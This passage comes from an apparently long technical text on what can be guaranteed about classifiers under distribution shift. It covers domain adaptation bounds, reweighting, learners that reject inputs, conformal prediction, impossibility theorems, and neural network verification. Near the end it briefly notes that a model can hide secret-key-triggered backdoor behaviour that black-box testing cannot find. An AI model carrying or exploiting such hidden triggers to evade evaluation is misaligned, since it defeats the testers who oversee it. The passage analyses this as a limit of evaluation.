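For straight lines in the plane, d is 3. At 95% confidence the allowance is 32 percentage points with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 3.8 points with a million.

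### Why the last term needs labels

The definition of λ includes an error rate on Q, which depends on labels the developer does not have. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can avoid this problem. A small version of their construction uses the whole numbers from 0 to 99. D consists of the odd numbers, all labelled 0, and Q consists of the even numbers. H contains the threshold classifiers, which assign 1 to every number below some cut-off and 0 to the rest.

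A developer who sees this data might choose the classifier that always answers 0. Its performance in deployment depends on the labels of the even numbers:

| Labels of the even numbers | Discrepancy | λ | Bound on error rate | True error rate on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| All 1 | 2% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive numbers. The counts of odd and even numbers in that run differ by at most one, out of 50 of each in total, so the discrepancy is 2%. But if only the even numbers have label 1, any threshold that classifies them all correctly misclassifies nearly all the odd numbers, so λ is 98%.

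The developer sees the same data in both cases, so the developer cannot calculate which value of λ is correct. No learning method can produce a classifier with an error rate below 50% in both cases, because any classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%.

Covariate shift holds in both cases because no number occurs under both distributions, so none changes its label. Giving each even number a tiny probability under D would not help unless the labelled sample were large enough to include many of them. *Impossibility Theorems* also shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough if the discrepancy is large. By the bound above, a small discrepancy and a small λ together are enough, but unlabelled data can confirm only that the discrepancy is small.

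A developer may still have good reason to believe that λ is small. If people can label both kinds of input by the same rule, a rich enough class should contain a classifier that does well on both. But enlarging H to make this more plausible also increases the discrepancy, because a larger class contains more pairs of classifiers that might disagree on the new inputs.

Recent work has tightened the bound without removing λ. A developer who trains for low error on D cannot expect err_D(f) to fall below the error rate of the best classifier in H. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes err_D(f) from the bound by using a different training objective. The resulting classifier's error rate on Q is at most disc(D, Q) + λ plus a small allowance, where the discrepancy now compares that classifier with each member of H. If the best classifier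 in H has a 5% error rate on D, the guarantee can improve by about 5 percentage points.

### Reweighting the test examples

Under covariate shift, a developer can use the test set to estimate the error rate on Q directly. Importance weighting gives each test input x the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / D(x),

which says how many times more common the input is in deployment. The error rate on Q is then the weighted average of the errors on D:

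err_Q(f) = E[ w(x) if f(x) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise ], for (x, y) drawn from D.

This works because multiplying D(x) by w(x) gives Q(x), while covariate shift keeps the chance of an error on each particular input the same.

Suppose the two groups in the example become equally common. Each member of A then gets a weight of 0.50/0.98 = 0.51, and each member of B gets 0.50/0.02 = 25. A test set of 10,000 examples from the original mix would typically contain 98 errors from A and 80 from B, so the weighted error rate is (0.51 × 98 + 25 × 80)/10,000 = 20.5%. The same weighting changes the certified accuracy from 69.2% to 50%. Both results are correct for the new mix.

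Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because about 200 examples from B now carry half the total weight. A common rule of thumb divides the number of examples by the average squared weight, which here is 0.98 × 0.51² + 0.02 × 25² = 12.8. By this rule, the 10,000 examples give about as much precision as 784 drawn directly from the new mix. The actual loss is even greater, because most errors occur in B. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, about the same as an estimate from 330 direct examples.

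A guaranteed bound also becomes looser, because each example can now contribute anything from 0 to 25, which raises the allowance in Hoeffding's inequality from 1.2 to 31 percentage points. Bounding each group separately gives a much tighter result. The error rate is at most 46% on B and 1.2% on A, each with 95% confidence, so the rate on the even mix is at most about 24% with at least 90% confidence.

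These calculations are easy because the operator can find the only two weights by counting. Exactly the same photograph hardly ever occurs twice, so weights for photographs have to come from a model of both distributions. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) warns that learning the ratio for each input may take unrealistically large samples from deployment. If some deployment inputs have zero probability under D, no finite weight can represent them.

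A limit on the largest weight gives a cruder guarantee without any reweighting. If no input is more than 25 times as common in deployment as in testing, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of 25. For the two-group classifier, the bound is 25 × 1.78% = 44.5%, slightly tighter than the 49.8% bound from total variation.

Reweighting can also make a classifier much worse if covariate shift does not hold. In one version of an example from *Impossibility Theorems*, the labelled inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the label is 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again. Deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, and the developer has to choose a threshold. Ordinary training gives a threshold of 0.7, which mislabels only 10% of the labelled data. Reweighted training uses only the inputs above 0.9, so it gives a threshold of 1.

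| Labels in deployment | Error rate after ordinary training | Error rate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (all 1) | 100% | 0% |
| Reversed (all 0) | 0% | 100% |

Again, the developer sees the same data in both rows.

Even when covariate shift holds and the weights are small, learning for a new distribution can take far too much data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the number of examples must sometimes grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In the version that Ben-David presented in 2012, no deployment input is more than twice as common as in the labelled data, and a very simple known class contains a perfect classifier for deployment. The labelled and unlabelled samples must still contain at least

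√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) N )

inputs in total, where N is the number of possible inputs, ε the allowed error rate and δ the allowed chance of failure. For black-and-white images of MNIST's size, N is 2⁷⁸⁴, so with ε = δ = 0.1 the requirement is about 10¹¹⁸. This is a worst case over possible tasks. Ben-David suggests assuming that boundaries between labels mostly pass through regions with few inputs, which lets a nearest-neighbour classifier succeed. But one term in its error guarantee shrinks very slowly. With ten input coordinates, halving that term takes 2,048 times as many labelled examples.

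### Learners that may reject the new data

A guarantee can be more useful if the learner is allowed to refuse the task. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled examples from D and unlabelled inputs from Q. It then either rejects Q or accepts it and outputs a classifier. In the simplest setting, one unknown rule from a known class labels both distributions correctly. The learner must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

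- If it accepts, the classifier's error rate on Q is at most ε.
- If the inputs have the same distribution under D and Q, it accepts.

The second condition rules out a learner that always rejects. Neither condition assumes anything about the inputs in Q, so the operator does not have to choose an uncertainty set.

One method checks whether the deployment inputs fall where the labelled data leave the answer uncertain. Suppose the true rule is a threshold, and the labelled examples have label 1 up to 0.499 and label 0 from 0.501. The true threshold must lie in the gap, so any threshold chosen there is right about every input outside it. The learner counts the deployment inputs in the gap. If there are none among 10,000, then by the zero-failure rule from earlier, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of Q lies in the gap, so the error rate on Q is also at most 0.03%. If many inputs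 fall in the gap, the learner rejects.

The uncertain region can be hard to shrink when inputs have many coordinates. For flat boundaries that need not pass through the centre of the data, this method alone can require exponentially many examples. A second method compares the moments of the deployment inputs, which are averages of products of a few coordinates, with those of D. If they differ noticeably, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the label.

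Moments matter because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If two polynomials are close on D and the moments of D and Q match, they are also close on Q. The method requires the true rule to lie everywhere between two polynomials that are close to each other on D. The fitted polynomial is close to both on D, so matching moments keep all three close on Q, and the fitted polynomial is therefore close to the true rule there.

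The number of moments grows quickly. An image with 784 pixels has about 16 billion products of up to four pixels. The proofs also require D to have a convenient form, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over lists of +1s and −1s, and photographs follow neither of these.

Later work relaxed some of these conditions:

- The original moment test may reject a distribution that differs only slightly from D. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, remove outliers instead of requiring the moments to match, so their learner accepts shifts in total variation up to a small multiple of ε. They still assume Gaussian or uniform training inputs.
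- Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the approach to networks that predict numbers. The training inputs can have any distribution in which extreme values are rare enough. They also need a limit on how extreme the deployment labels can be, and prove that some such limit is necessary.

Efficient methods need some conditions on D. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that if a fast learner of this kind worked for every D, even only for flat boundaries, it would also solve a learning problem that researchers have been unable to solve for decades. This result does not apply if the developer can request labels for chosen inputs before seeing the deployment data.

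### Classifiers that refuse individual inputs

Rejecting an entire deployment distribution wastes any inputs that the classifier could have handled. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, therefore allow a classifier to abstain on some inputs and answer the rest. Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier f on the labelled data. It then decides where to abstain:

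1. Search the class for another classifier c that agrees with f on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, counting only those not yet refused.
2. If such a c exists, refuse every input on which c and f disagree, and repeat the search.
3. If none exists, stop and answer the remaining inputs with f.

The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and that f makes no errors on the training data. The true rule therefore agrees with f on every training input. If f answered more than a share ε of the deployment inputs wrongly, the true rule would qualify as c, and the search would not have stopped. Each round refuses more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never refuses a training input, so it should refuse few fresh inputs from D.

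This argument holds even if an attacker studies f and then chooses every deployment input, so the inputs need not be independent or come from a distribution. In the test set attack described earlier, the attacker finds one mistake and submits it thousands of times. Rejectron would find a classifier that disagrees with f on that input and refuse all the copies. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this attack on handwritten letters, and also mixed capitals into the test data of a classifier trained only on lower-case letters. A simple variant of the algorithm kept accuracy high and refused mostly the repeated errors and the capitals. But the operator must collect a batch of inputs before deciding which to refuse, so some answers must wait or be withdrawn later.

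With n labelled examples, n deployment inputs and a class of VC dimension d, the guarantee uses the quantity

ε* = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier answers wrongly on at most 2ε* of Q and refuses at most ε* of D. For d = 3 and a million examples of each kind, ε* is 1.9% at 95% confidence. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for neural networks, bringing ε* below 100% takes about 160 million examples. Finding c can also be computationally hard. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster algorithms for several simple classes, again under conditions on D.

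No such limit applies to refusals on Q, since a classifier may have to refuse every input from an unfamiliar source. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the refusal rate on Q is at most the rate on D plus the total variation distance between D and Q. If no input is more than 25 times as common under Q as under D, the refusal rate on Q is also at most 25 times the rate on D. In the two-group example, a classifier that refuses 1% of D could refuse 25% of an even mix if all its refusals were in group B. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such uneven refusals can harm people, and recommend collecting more diverse training data when they occur.

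Klivans, Patel and co-authors show how to convert a learner that rejects whole distributions into one that rejects single inputs, provided the original learner works for every D. When the original learner rejects, it has detected a difference between the training and deployment inputs. The conversion uses such differences to divide the inputs into regions. It rejects regions that contain almost only deployment inputs and runs the original learner separately in each region where the two sets are still mixed.

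In their basic form, both kinds of learner still assume that the same labelling rule applies in training and deployment and that this rule belongs to a known class. An unfamiliar disease on a lung scan fits this assumption if doctors would always have called such a scan abnormal, but a change in the law about which images are illegal violates it. If no rule in the class is perfect on both distributions, the error guarantees again include λ or a similar term. For learners that reject distributions, Klivans and colleagues prove that an error proportional to λ is unavoidable. For learners that refuse inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule has an error rate of η on both distributions, errors and refusals together can be of order √η, which is something like 10% when η is 1%.

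### Estimating accuracy from confidence and disagreement

Operators of large neural networks often want only an estimate of accuracy on new inputs. In 2022, Saurabh Garg and co-authors proposed a method that uses the classifier's confidence in its chosen label. The operator sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those examples. The share of deployment inputs above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy.

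In the two-group example, accuracy on the test distribution is 98.22%. If 99% of A and 60% of B are above the threshold, matching the accuracy in each group, the estimate for an even mix is 79.5%, which is correct. But if the classifier is equally confident about both groups, 98.22% of each will be above the threshold, and the estimate will be 98.22% for every mix, even for B alone, where the true accuracy is 60%.

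Elan Rosenfeld and Garg proposed a more cautious method in 2023. It trains a second classifier to agree with the first on the original data and disagree with it as much as possible on the deployment inputs. Adding the increase in their disagreement from the original data to the deployment inputs to the first classifier's original error rate gives an upper bound on its error rate in deployment. Apart from sampling error, the bound is valid if the first classifier's disagreement with the true labels grows no more than its disagreement with the second classifier.

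The example of odd and even numbers shows how this method can fail. If the second classifier must be a threshold, it can disagree with the constant answer 0 on at most 2% of the even numbers without also disagreeing on some odd ones. The method then gives a bound of 2%, although the true error rate may be 100%. A more flexible second classifier could tell odd numbers from even ones, but the bound would then be 100% even if the first classifier makes no errors. No other estimator can determine the accuracy from these data, because they are the same whether it is 0% or 100%.

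Labelling a small random sample of deployment inputs is enough to bound the error rate in deployment. If an operator labels 200 inputs from the even mix and finds 41 errors, the exact binomial upper bound is about 26% at 95% confidence. Reweighting 10,000 old test examples gave a bound of 24%, but at lower confidence and only under covariate shift. The bound from the new labels requires no assumption about how the old and new distributions are related, although the operator will need more labels if the distribution changes again.

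## What distribution-free methods provably cannot do

In the example of odd and even numbers, no method could succeed because two different sets of labels produced exactly the same data. Similar constructions limit what any method can do without assumptions about the distribution. These limits apply to learning, guarantees for individual inputs, error bounds computed from training data, and regions that testing rarely reaches. Most of them hold even when training and deployment share the same distribution.

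### Averages over all possible tasks

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, is that all learning algorithms have the same error on unseen inputs when it is averaged over all possible tasks. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner knows whether each of six kinds is tasty and has to predict the other two. Those two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so every learner's average error is 50%.

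The same counting works for any finite set of inputs. If every way of labelling them is equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of 50% on inputs outside its training set. Cross-validation picks the learning method that does best on held-out data, while "anti-cross-validation" picks the one that does worst. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the two therefore perform equally well on average over all labellings.

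The obvious reply is that real tasks are not drawn uniformly from all possible tasks. If they were, the label of each unseen input would be a fair coin toss, whatever the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that assuming a uniform draw amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The assumption also poorly describes the tasks people care about. Ordinary networks label more than 99% of MNIST's test digits correctly, which would practically never happen if the labels were random.

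Wolpert answers that he uses the uniform average to compare algorithms, not as a belief about the world. Knowing that real tasks are not uniform doesn't tell anyone which algorithm suits those tasks, and if we average over all possible distributions of tasks, the algorithms again perform equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average needs the same justification as the first. They also question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to tasks at all. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) instead gives simpler labellings more weight, which favours learners that prefer simple rules, but it notes that not every non-uniform weighting makes some learners better than others.

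Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker conclusion, that no algorithm that uses only data succeeds on every task that some other algorithm can learn. They add that many standard methods also take a class of candidate rules as input, and that the methods' guarantees are relative to that class. This reading seems right for classifiers. The theorem shows that a method's success on photographs depends on some regularity in photographs and their labels, but it gives no reason to doubt a method that works on them.

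### A bad task for every learner

A finite version of the theorem needs no average over tasks in its conclusion. It appears in a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*. Suppose a learner A receives m labelled examples, and m is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution D on which some rule makes no errors, but

P[ error rate of A's classifier on D ≥ 1/8 ] ≥ 1/7,

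where the probability is over the draw of the training set. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote a formal version of this theorem and its proof.

The proof takes 2m of the inputs, makes them equally likely, and labels them by tossing coins. The learner sees at most m of them, so at least half remain unseen, and it mislabels each unseen input with probability one half. Its expected error, averaged over all labellings, is therefore at least 1/4, so at least one labelling gives an expected error of 1/4 or more. For that labelling, let p be the probability that the error rate is at least 1/8. The expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which is at least 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7.

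Real training sets easily meet the condition on m, because they contain only a tiny fraction of all possible images. The limit is stricter with more labels. With ten equally likely labels, the learner mislabels nine in ten unseen inputs on average, which raises the expected error in the proof from 25% to 45%. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a general version for any number of labels and uses it to derive limits for language models.

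However, the bad distribution depends on the learner, and another learner can do perfectly on it. A test set of fresh draws from the bad distribution would still reveal the high error rate. The theorem is also consistent with PAC learning, which assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class of limited VC dimension, whereas the theorem's proof needs every labelling of 2m inputs to be possible.

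Restricting the class is not enough if the training data come from the wrong part of the input space. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves this for classes with as few as three rules. Each rule answers yes or no, so on any given input at least two of the three give the same answer. Since there are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, some pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. A data source that presents those inputs first can supply any number of examples without showing which of the two rules is correct. If the training examples are instead drawn independently from the deployment distribution, failing to distinguish the two rules does little harm, because rules that agree on nearly all the training examples will usually agree on nearly all deployment inputs too.

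### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the best-known way to attach a distribution-free guarantee to individual predictions. It outputs a set of labels, and a larger set signals more uncertainty. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a label fits an input, such as one minus the probability that the network gives to that label.
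2. Calculate the scores of n held-out calibration examples with their correct labels.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, output every label with a score of at most q.

The set then contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. When the score for the new example's correct label is added to the 99 calibration scores, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

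This argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but a change in the distribution between calibration and deployment usually breaks this condition. The argument holds however bad the network is, although a bad network or a poorly chosen score produces large prediction sets.

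The guarantee is marginal, so in the two-group example, the sets can have 90% coverage while containing the correct label for 91.9% of group A and for nobody in group B. If the two groups became equally common, coverage would fall to 46%.

### Why no method can cover every input

A stronger guarantee would hold separately for each input:

P[ correct label is in the set, given X = x ] ≥ 1 − α, for every D and almost every x.

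A distribution-free guarantee of at least 90% coverage at every input would hold under any covariate shift that adds no inputs that are impossible under D, because average coverage would also be at least 90%. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that only uninformative prediction sets can satisfy this guarantee. For numerical predictions, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) states that the prediction interval must have infinite average length at almost every input that individually has probability zero.

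The proof uses a region so small that the calibration data almost certainly contain no example from it. Suppose there are ten labels, 10,000 calibration examples and a required coverage of 90%. If a region around x has a probability of one in a billion, the chance that any calibration example falls inside it is at most one in 100,000. Let a second distribution match D outside this region but give every input inside it the label "cat". Under the second distribution, the method must include "cat" in its sets for the region at least 90% of the time. The two distributions differ only inside the region, where calibration examples almost never fall, so the method must include "cat" there almost as often under D.

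The same argument applies to "dog" and every other label. Each of the ten labels must appear about 90% of the time, so the average set contains about nine labels. A program could do as well by ignoring the input and listing all ten labels 90% of the time and none otherwise. With numerical predictions, every possible number must appear in the interval 90% of the time, so the interval's average length is infinite.

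The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur, such as answers to a short questionnaire, because an operator can calibrate each combination of answers separately. Nor does it show that conformal sets perform badly on any particular photograph. If we assume that label probabilities under D change smoothly from one input to the next, nearby examples are informative, and some methods approach the stronger guarantee as the data grow.

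This limit does not apply to robustness certificates, even though they are pointwise, because the proof changes only the correct labels inside the region and a certificate does not depend on those labels. The theorem rules out a useful distribution-free guarantee that the prediction at each input is correct.

### Guarantees for groups

One compromise is to require coverage of 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share s of the population. Marginal coverage of 1 − αs is enough, because if the sets failed on more than a fraction α of such a group, those failures alone would exceed αs of the whole population. With this approach, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of the population needs marginal coverage of 99.9%.

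Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this crude solution, so the intervals must be wide even when the data are simple. Suppose a model predicts changes in patients' blood pressure, and its errors follow the same Gaussian distribution for every patient. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations either side of the prediction covers 95% of every group. But a method that guarantees this coverage for every distribution and every group of at least 2% must use intervals averaging at least 3.29 standard deviations either side. These intervals are at least 68% wider on average because the guarantee must hold even if some group behaves differently.

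Coverage is much easier to guarantee for groups specified in advance. An operator can run conformal prediction separately in each group. With 200 calibration examples from group B, the 95% threshold is the 191st smallest of B's own scores. If both groups have 95% coverage, every mix of them does too, as long as nothing changes within either group. Each group needs at least 19 calibration examples for 95% coverage, because with fewer the method has to output every label. The prediction sets for B may also be large, since the classifier often mislabels examples from B.

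Named groups can overlap, as in "all patients similar to this one". Barber and colleagues give each input the widest interval needed by any sufficiently large group that contains it. How informative these intervals are depends on the richness of the collection of groups, measured by its VC dimension. If this dimension is small compared with the number of calibration examples in the smallest groups, the intervals are close to the best of their kind. Barber and colleagues also prove that if the dimension is too large, the crude solution is again the best possible under a slightly stronger version of the guarantee for all exchangeable data.

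Images whose pixel values are close to those of a given image form a ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the collection of all balls has a VC dimension of 3,073. By their theorem, 1,535 or fewer examples cannot give a useful guarantee for every large enough ball.

### Error bounds from training data

The VC bounds described earlier are vacuous for large networks, and researchers have looked for a better formula to explain why such networks make few errors. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that if the class of classifiers is rich compared with the training set, no formula based only on the training set and the trained classifier can be accurate for every distribution and learning algorithm.

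Suppose the class can label 1,000 particular images in every possible way, and a learner receives 500 labelled examples drawn uniformly at random from those images, leaving at least 500 images unseen. If the learner outputs the true rule, its error rate is zero. If it instead outputs a random rule that fits the training data, it mislabels about half the unseen images, so its error rate is around 25% or more. In both cases the formula receives a training set and a rule that fits it, and nothing in these inputs distinguishes the cases. Any single estimate is therefore off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

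For a class of VC dimension d and n training examples, with n at most d/2, the general limit on accuracy is approximately

(d − n) / (4d),

which is at least 1/8. In at least one of the two cases, an estimate misses by this much about half the time or more. A bound that is valid for every distribution must allow for the bad case, so it will be loose in the good one.

This limit does not apply to test-set bounds, because a test set adds examples that had no influence on the classifier. Nor does it apply to the earlier bound of 12.4% for a CIFAR-10 network, because that bound also used unlabelled images and extra networks.

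Designing the formula with full knowledge of the learning algorithm helps only in part. Gastpar and colleagues show this with parity rules, which report whether the number of 1s in certain positions of an input is odd. Any two parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose an algorithm favours some of these rules and chooses a favoured one whenever it fits the data. Its error rate is zero if the chosen rule is the true one, but 50% if the true rule is a different one that fits the same data. The same data give the same estimate, so the estimate must again be at least 25 points off in one of the two cases. For a natural family of such algorithms, they prove that every estimator has some distribution on which, more than 14% of the time, its estimate is off by at least 25 points.

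An algorithm that learns some tasks well from limited data cannot also have an accurate error estimate on every task. An algorithm that always outputs the same rule learns nothing, but it can have such an estimate because its training error is a reliable measure of its true error.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives a related result for particular linear classifiers and neural networks that learn their task well. Their decision boundaries are mostly simple but have microscopic irregularities. These irregularities make a uniform bound nearly vacuous, even if it only has to hold for the low-error models that training produces.

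Neither result shows that a particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge disagreement about which published bounds their theorems cover, and say that some researchers think a bound need not be accurate on every distribution. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state which distributions or algorithms it is meant to be tight for. This is reasonable because photographs with their usual labels are very different from 1,000 images with random labels.

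### Regions that testing rarely reaches

All the limits so far, except the one with three rules, apply when training and deployment share a distribution. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a tester who draws inputs from one distribution and wants to know the average loss on another. One example is a self-driving car tested on roads that rarely have snow, then sold to someone who drives in snow on almost every trip.

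Let ε be the probability of a certain region in testing and δ its probability in deployment. (Elsewhere δ is the chance that a bound fails.) Two models behave identically outside the region, but inside it their average losses differ by L. The tester sees the outputs on m independent test inputs. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the expected error of any estimate of the deployment loss is at least

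(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

When L = 1, one model never fails and the other fails on every input in the region. If ε = 10⁻⁵, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.5, the test inputs all miss the region with probability (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In that case both models give the same outputs on the test inputs, although one fails on half of deployment inputs and the other on none. The formula gives an expected error of at least 0.11.

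The true limit is about twice as high as the one Srivastava proves, because the proof counts only estimates on the wrong side of the midpoint. The distances from any estimate to 0 and to 0.5 add up to at least 0.5, so they average at least 0.25, and 90% of that is about 0.23.

| Test inputs | Chance that all miss the region | Srivastava's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.046 |
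| 300,000 | 5% | 0.006 |

The zero-failure rule from earlier still holds here. After 10,000 tests without a failure, it bounds the error rate on the test distribution at 0.03%, and the faulty model's true rate there is 0.001%. But the bound does not carry over to deployment, where the region is 50,000 times as common.

The theorem does not show that real models have such regions. It also assumes that the tester cannot choose the inputs. Someone who suspects that snow is a problem can test in snow, and about 300 trips without a failure would bound the failure rate there at 1%. Srivastava also gives a bound for testers who choose every input, but with the same ε, L and number of tests it is only about 0.000002. The proof scatters the region at random, so deployment inputs, like test inputs, rarely reach it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, a model can contain behaviour that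 someone with a secret key can trigger but no efficient tester can find by trying inputs.

### Robust learning is still possible

None of these results rules out learning to resist attacks. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) extends PAC learning to robust error. In the simplest version, some classifier in a known class has zero robust error on D. The learner must, with high probability, find a classifier with robust error at most ε, using a number of examples that does not depend on D.

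"VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly" proves that adversarially robust learning is possible for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets, even infinite ones. But the learner may have to output a classifier from outside the class.

A learner that must choose one classifier from a class can fail even when the class has low VC dimension and contains a perfectly robust classifier. In one construction, the correct answer is always "yes", and every classifier answers "yes" except at a few weak points within the perturbation sets of certain inputs. No two classifiers share a weak point, so the class has a VC dimension of at most 1. Even if the learner is given every classifier's weak points, the training sample doesn't show which other inputs the distribution contains, so the learner's choice is a guess. For any sample size, there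 is a class of this kind, containing a perfectly robust classifier, and a distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A majority vote of three classifiers avoids the problem because at most one of them can be wrong at any point.

The general method also uses a vote. It fits classifiers robustly to small subsets of the training data, concentrating on perturbed inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong, until a majority is right on every perturbed version of every training example. It then keeps only a few of them, so the final vote depends on a small part of the training set. Memorisation therefore cannot explain its accuracy on the rest, and its robust error on D must be low.

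The number of examples needed is at most of order

(v × v* / ε) × log(v × v* / ε),

plus a term for the chance of failure. Here v is the VC dimension and v* is the VC dimension after inputs and classifiers swap roles. For flat boundaries, v* is roughly proportional to v, but for some classes it grows exponentially. At v = 10 it can be as high as 2,047, and for a neural network with a VC dimension in the millions an exponential guarantee would be useless. Robust learning can also need more data than ordinary learning on simple distributions. Montasser and colleagues cite a family of Gaussian examples with d coordinates where ordinary learning needs a fixed number of examples but robust learning needs at least of order √d / log d.

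The guarantee also assumes that the original inputs in deployment come from the training distribution, so it does not cover the test set attack.

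## Guarantees that need no input distribution

The impossibility results in the previous section apply to methods that must infer the right answer for new inputs from examples. Sometimes engineers can specify how a network should behave across a whole range of inputs, the correct label arrives after each prediction, or a program can check each answer. Each of these provides extra information that makes it possible to prove something useful without assuming anything about the input distribution.

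### Rules for a whole range of inputs

A local certificate covers a small ball around one example, but a complete verifier can search any region defined by linear inequalities. The best-known application is to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looked up the recommended manoeuvre in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified flight hardware. Developers therefore built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Earlier versions of the system had been tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a fault between the tested points, however many are run.

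Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks it uses.

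Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with a verifier of the same name. One property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

"Clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead,
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where π is head-on, and
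- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960.

At these speeds the aircraft are less than a second apart. Reluplex took about eight hours in total to prove that no input in this region violates the property for any of the 42 networks tested. The proofs cover infinitely many inputs, and a change in air traffic cannot invalidate them.

This was possible because the inputs are a few measurements with a clear physical meaning. An engineer can describe a dangerous situation with a handful of inequalities and work out from the geometry which advice would be wrong. Having few inputs also allows the networks to be small, here 300 ReLUs each, which keeps the search manageable. A photograph has many thousands of coordinates, and nobody knows which inequalities pick out the photographs that show a stop sign, since anyone who did could use those inequalities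 as the classifier.

Even with only five inputs, it is hard to write the right property. The head-on property, as written, covers headings up to 2.4 degrees to one side of head-on but not to the other. It also doesn't specify which way to turn, or show that turning would prevent a collision. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

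For one network, Reluplex found an input on which the advice disagreed with the original table, confirming a fault that had also appeared in simulations. Large regions can be too hard to search. Reluplex ran out of time on the property that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, which covered the full range of distances and angles. It also used rounded arithmetic, with checks that kept the errors small but did not guarantee that its proofs were sound.

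### Classifiers that abstain near boundaries

Some properties can be written for images because they compare a network's outputs with each other, without using the correct label. For example, Katz and colleagues tried to prove that any two inputs within a fixed distance of each other get similar scores. Their method worked only on small networks. It analyses two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and it has to cover the whole input space.

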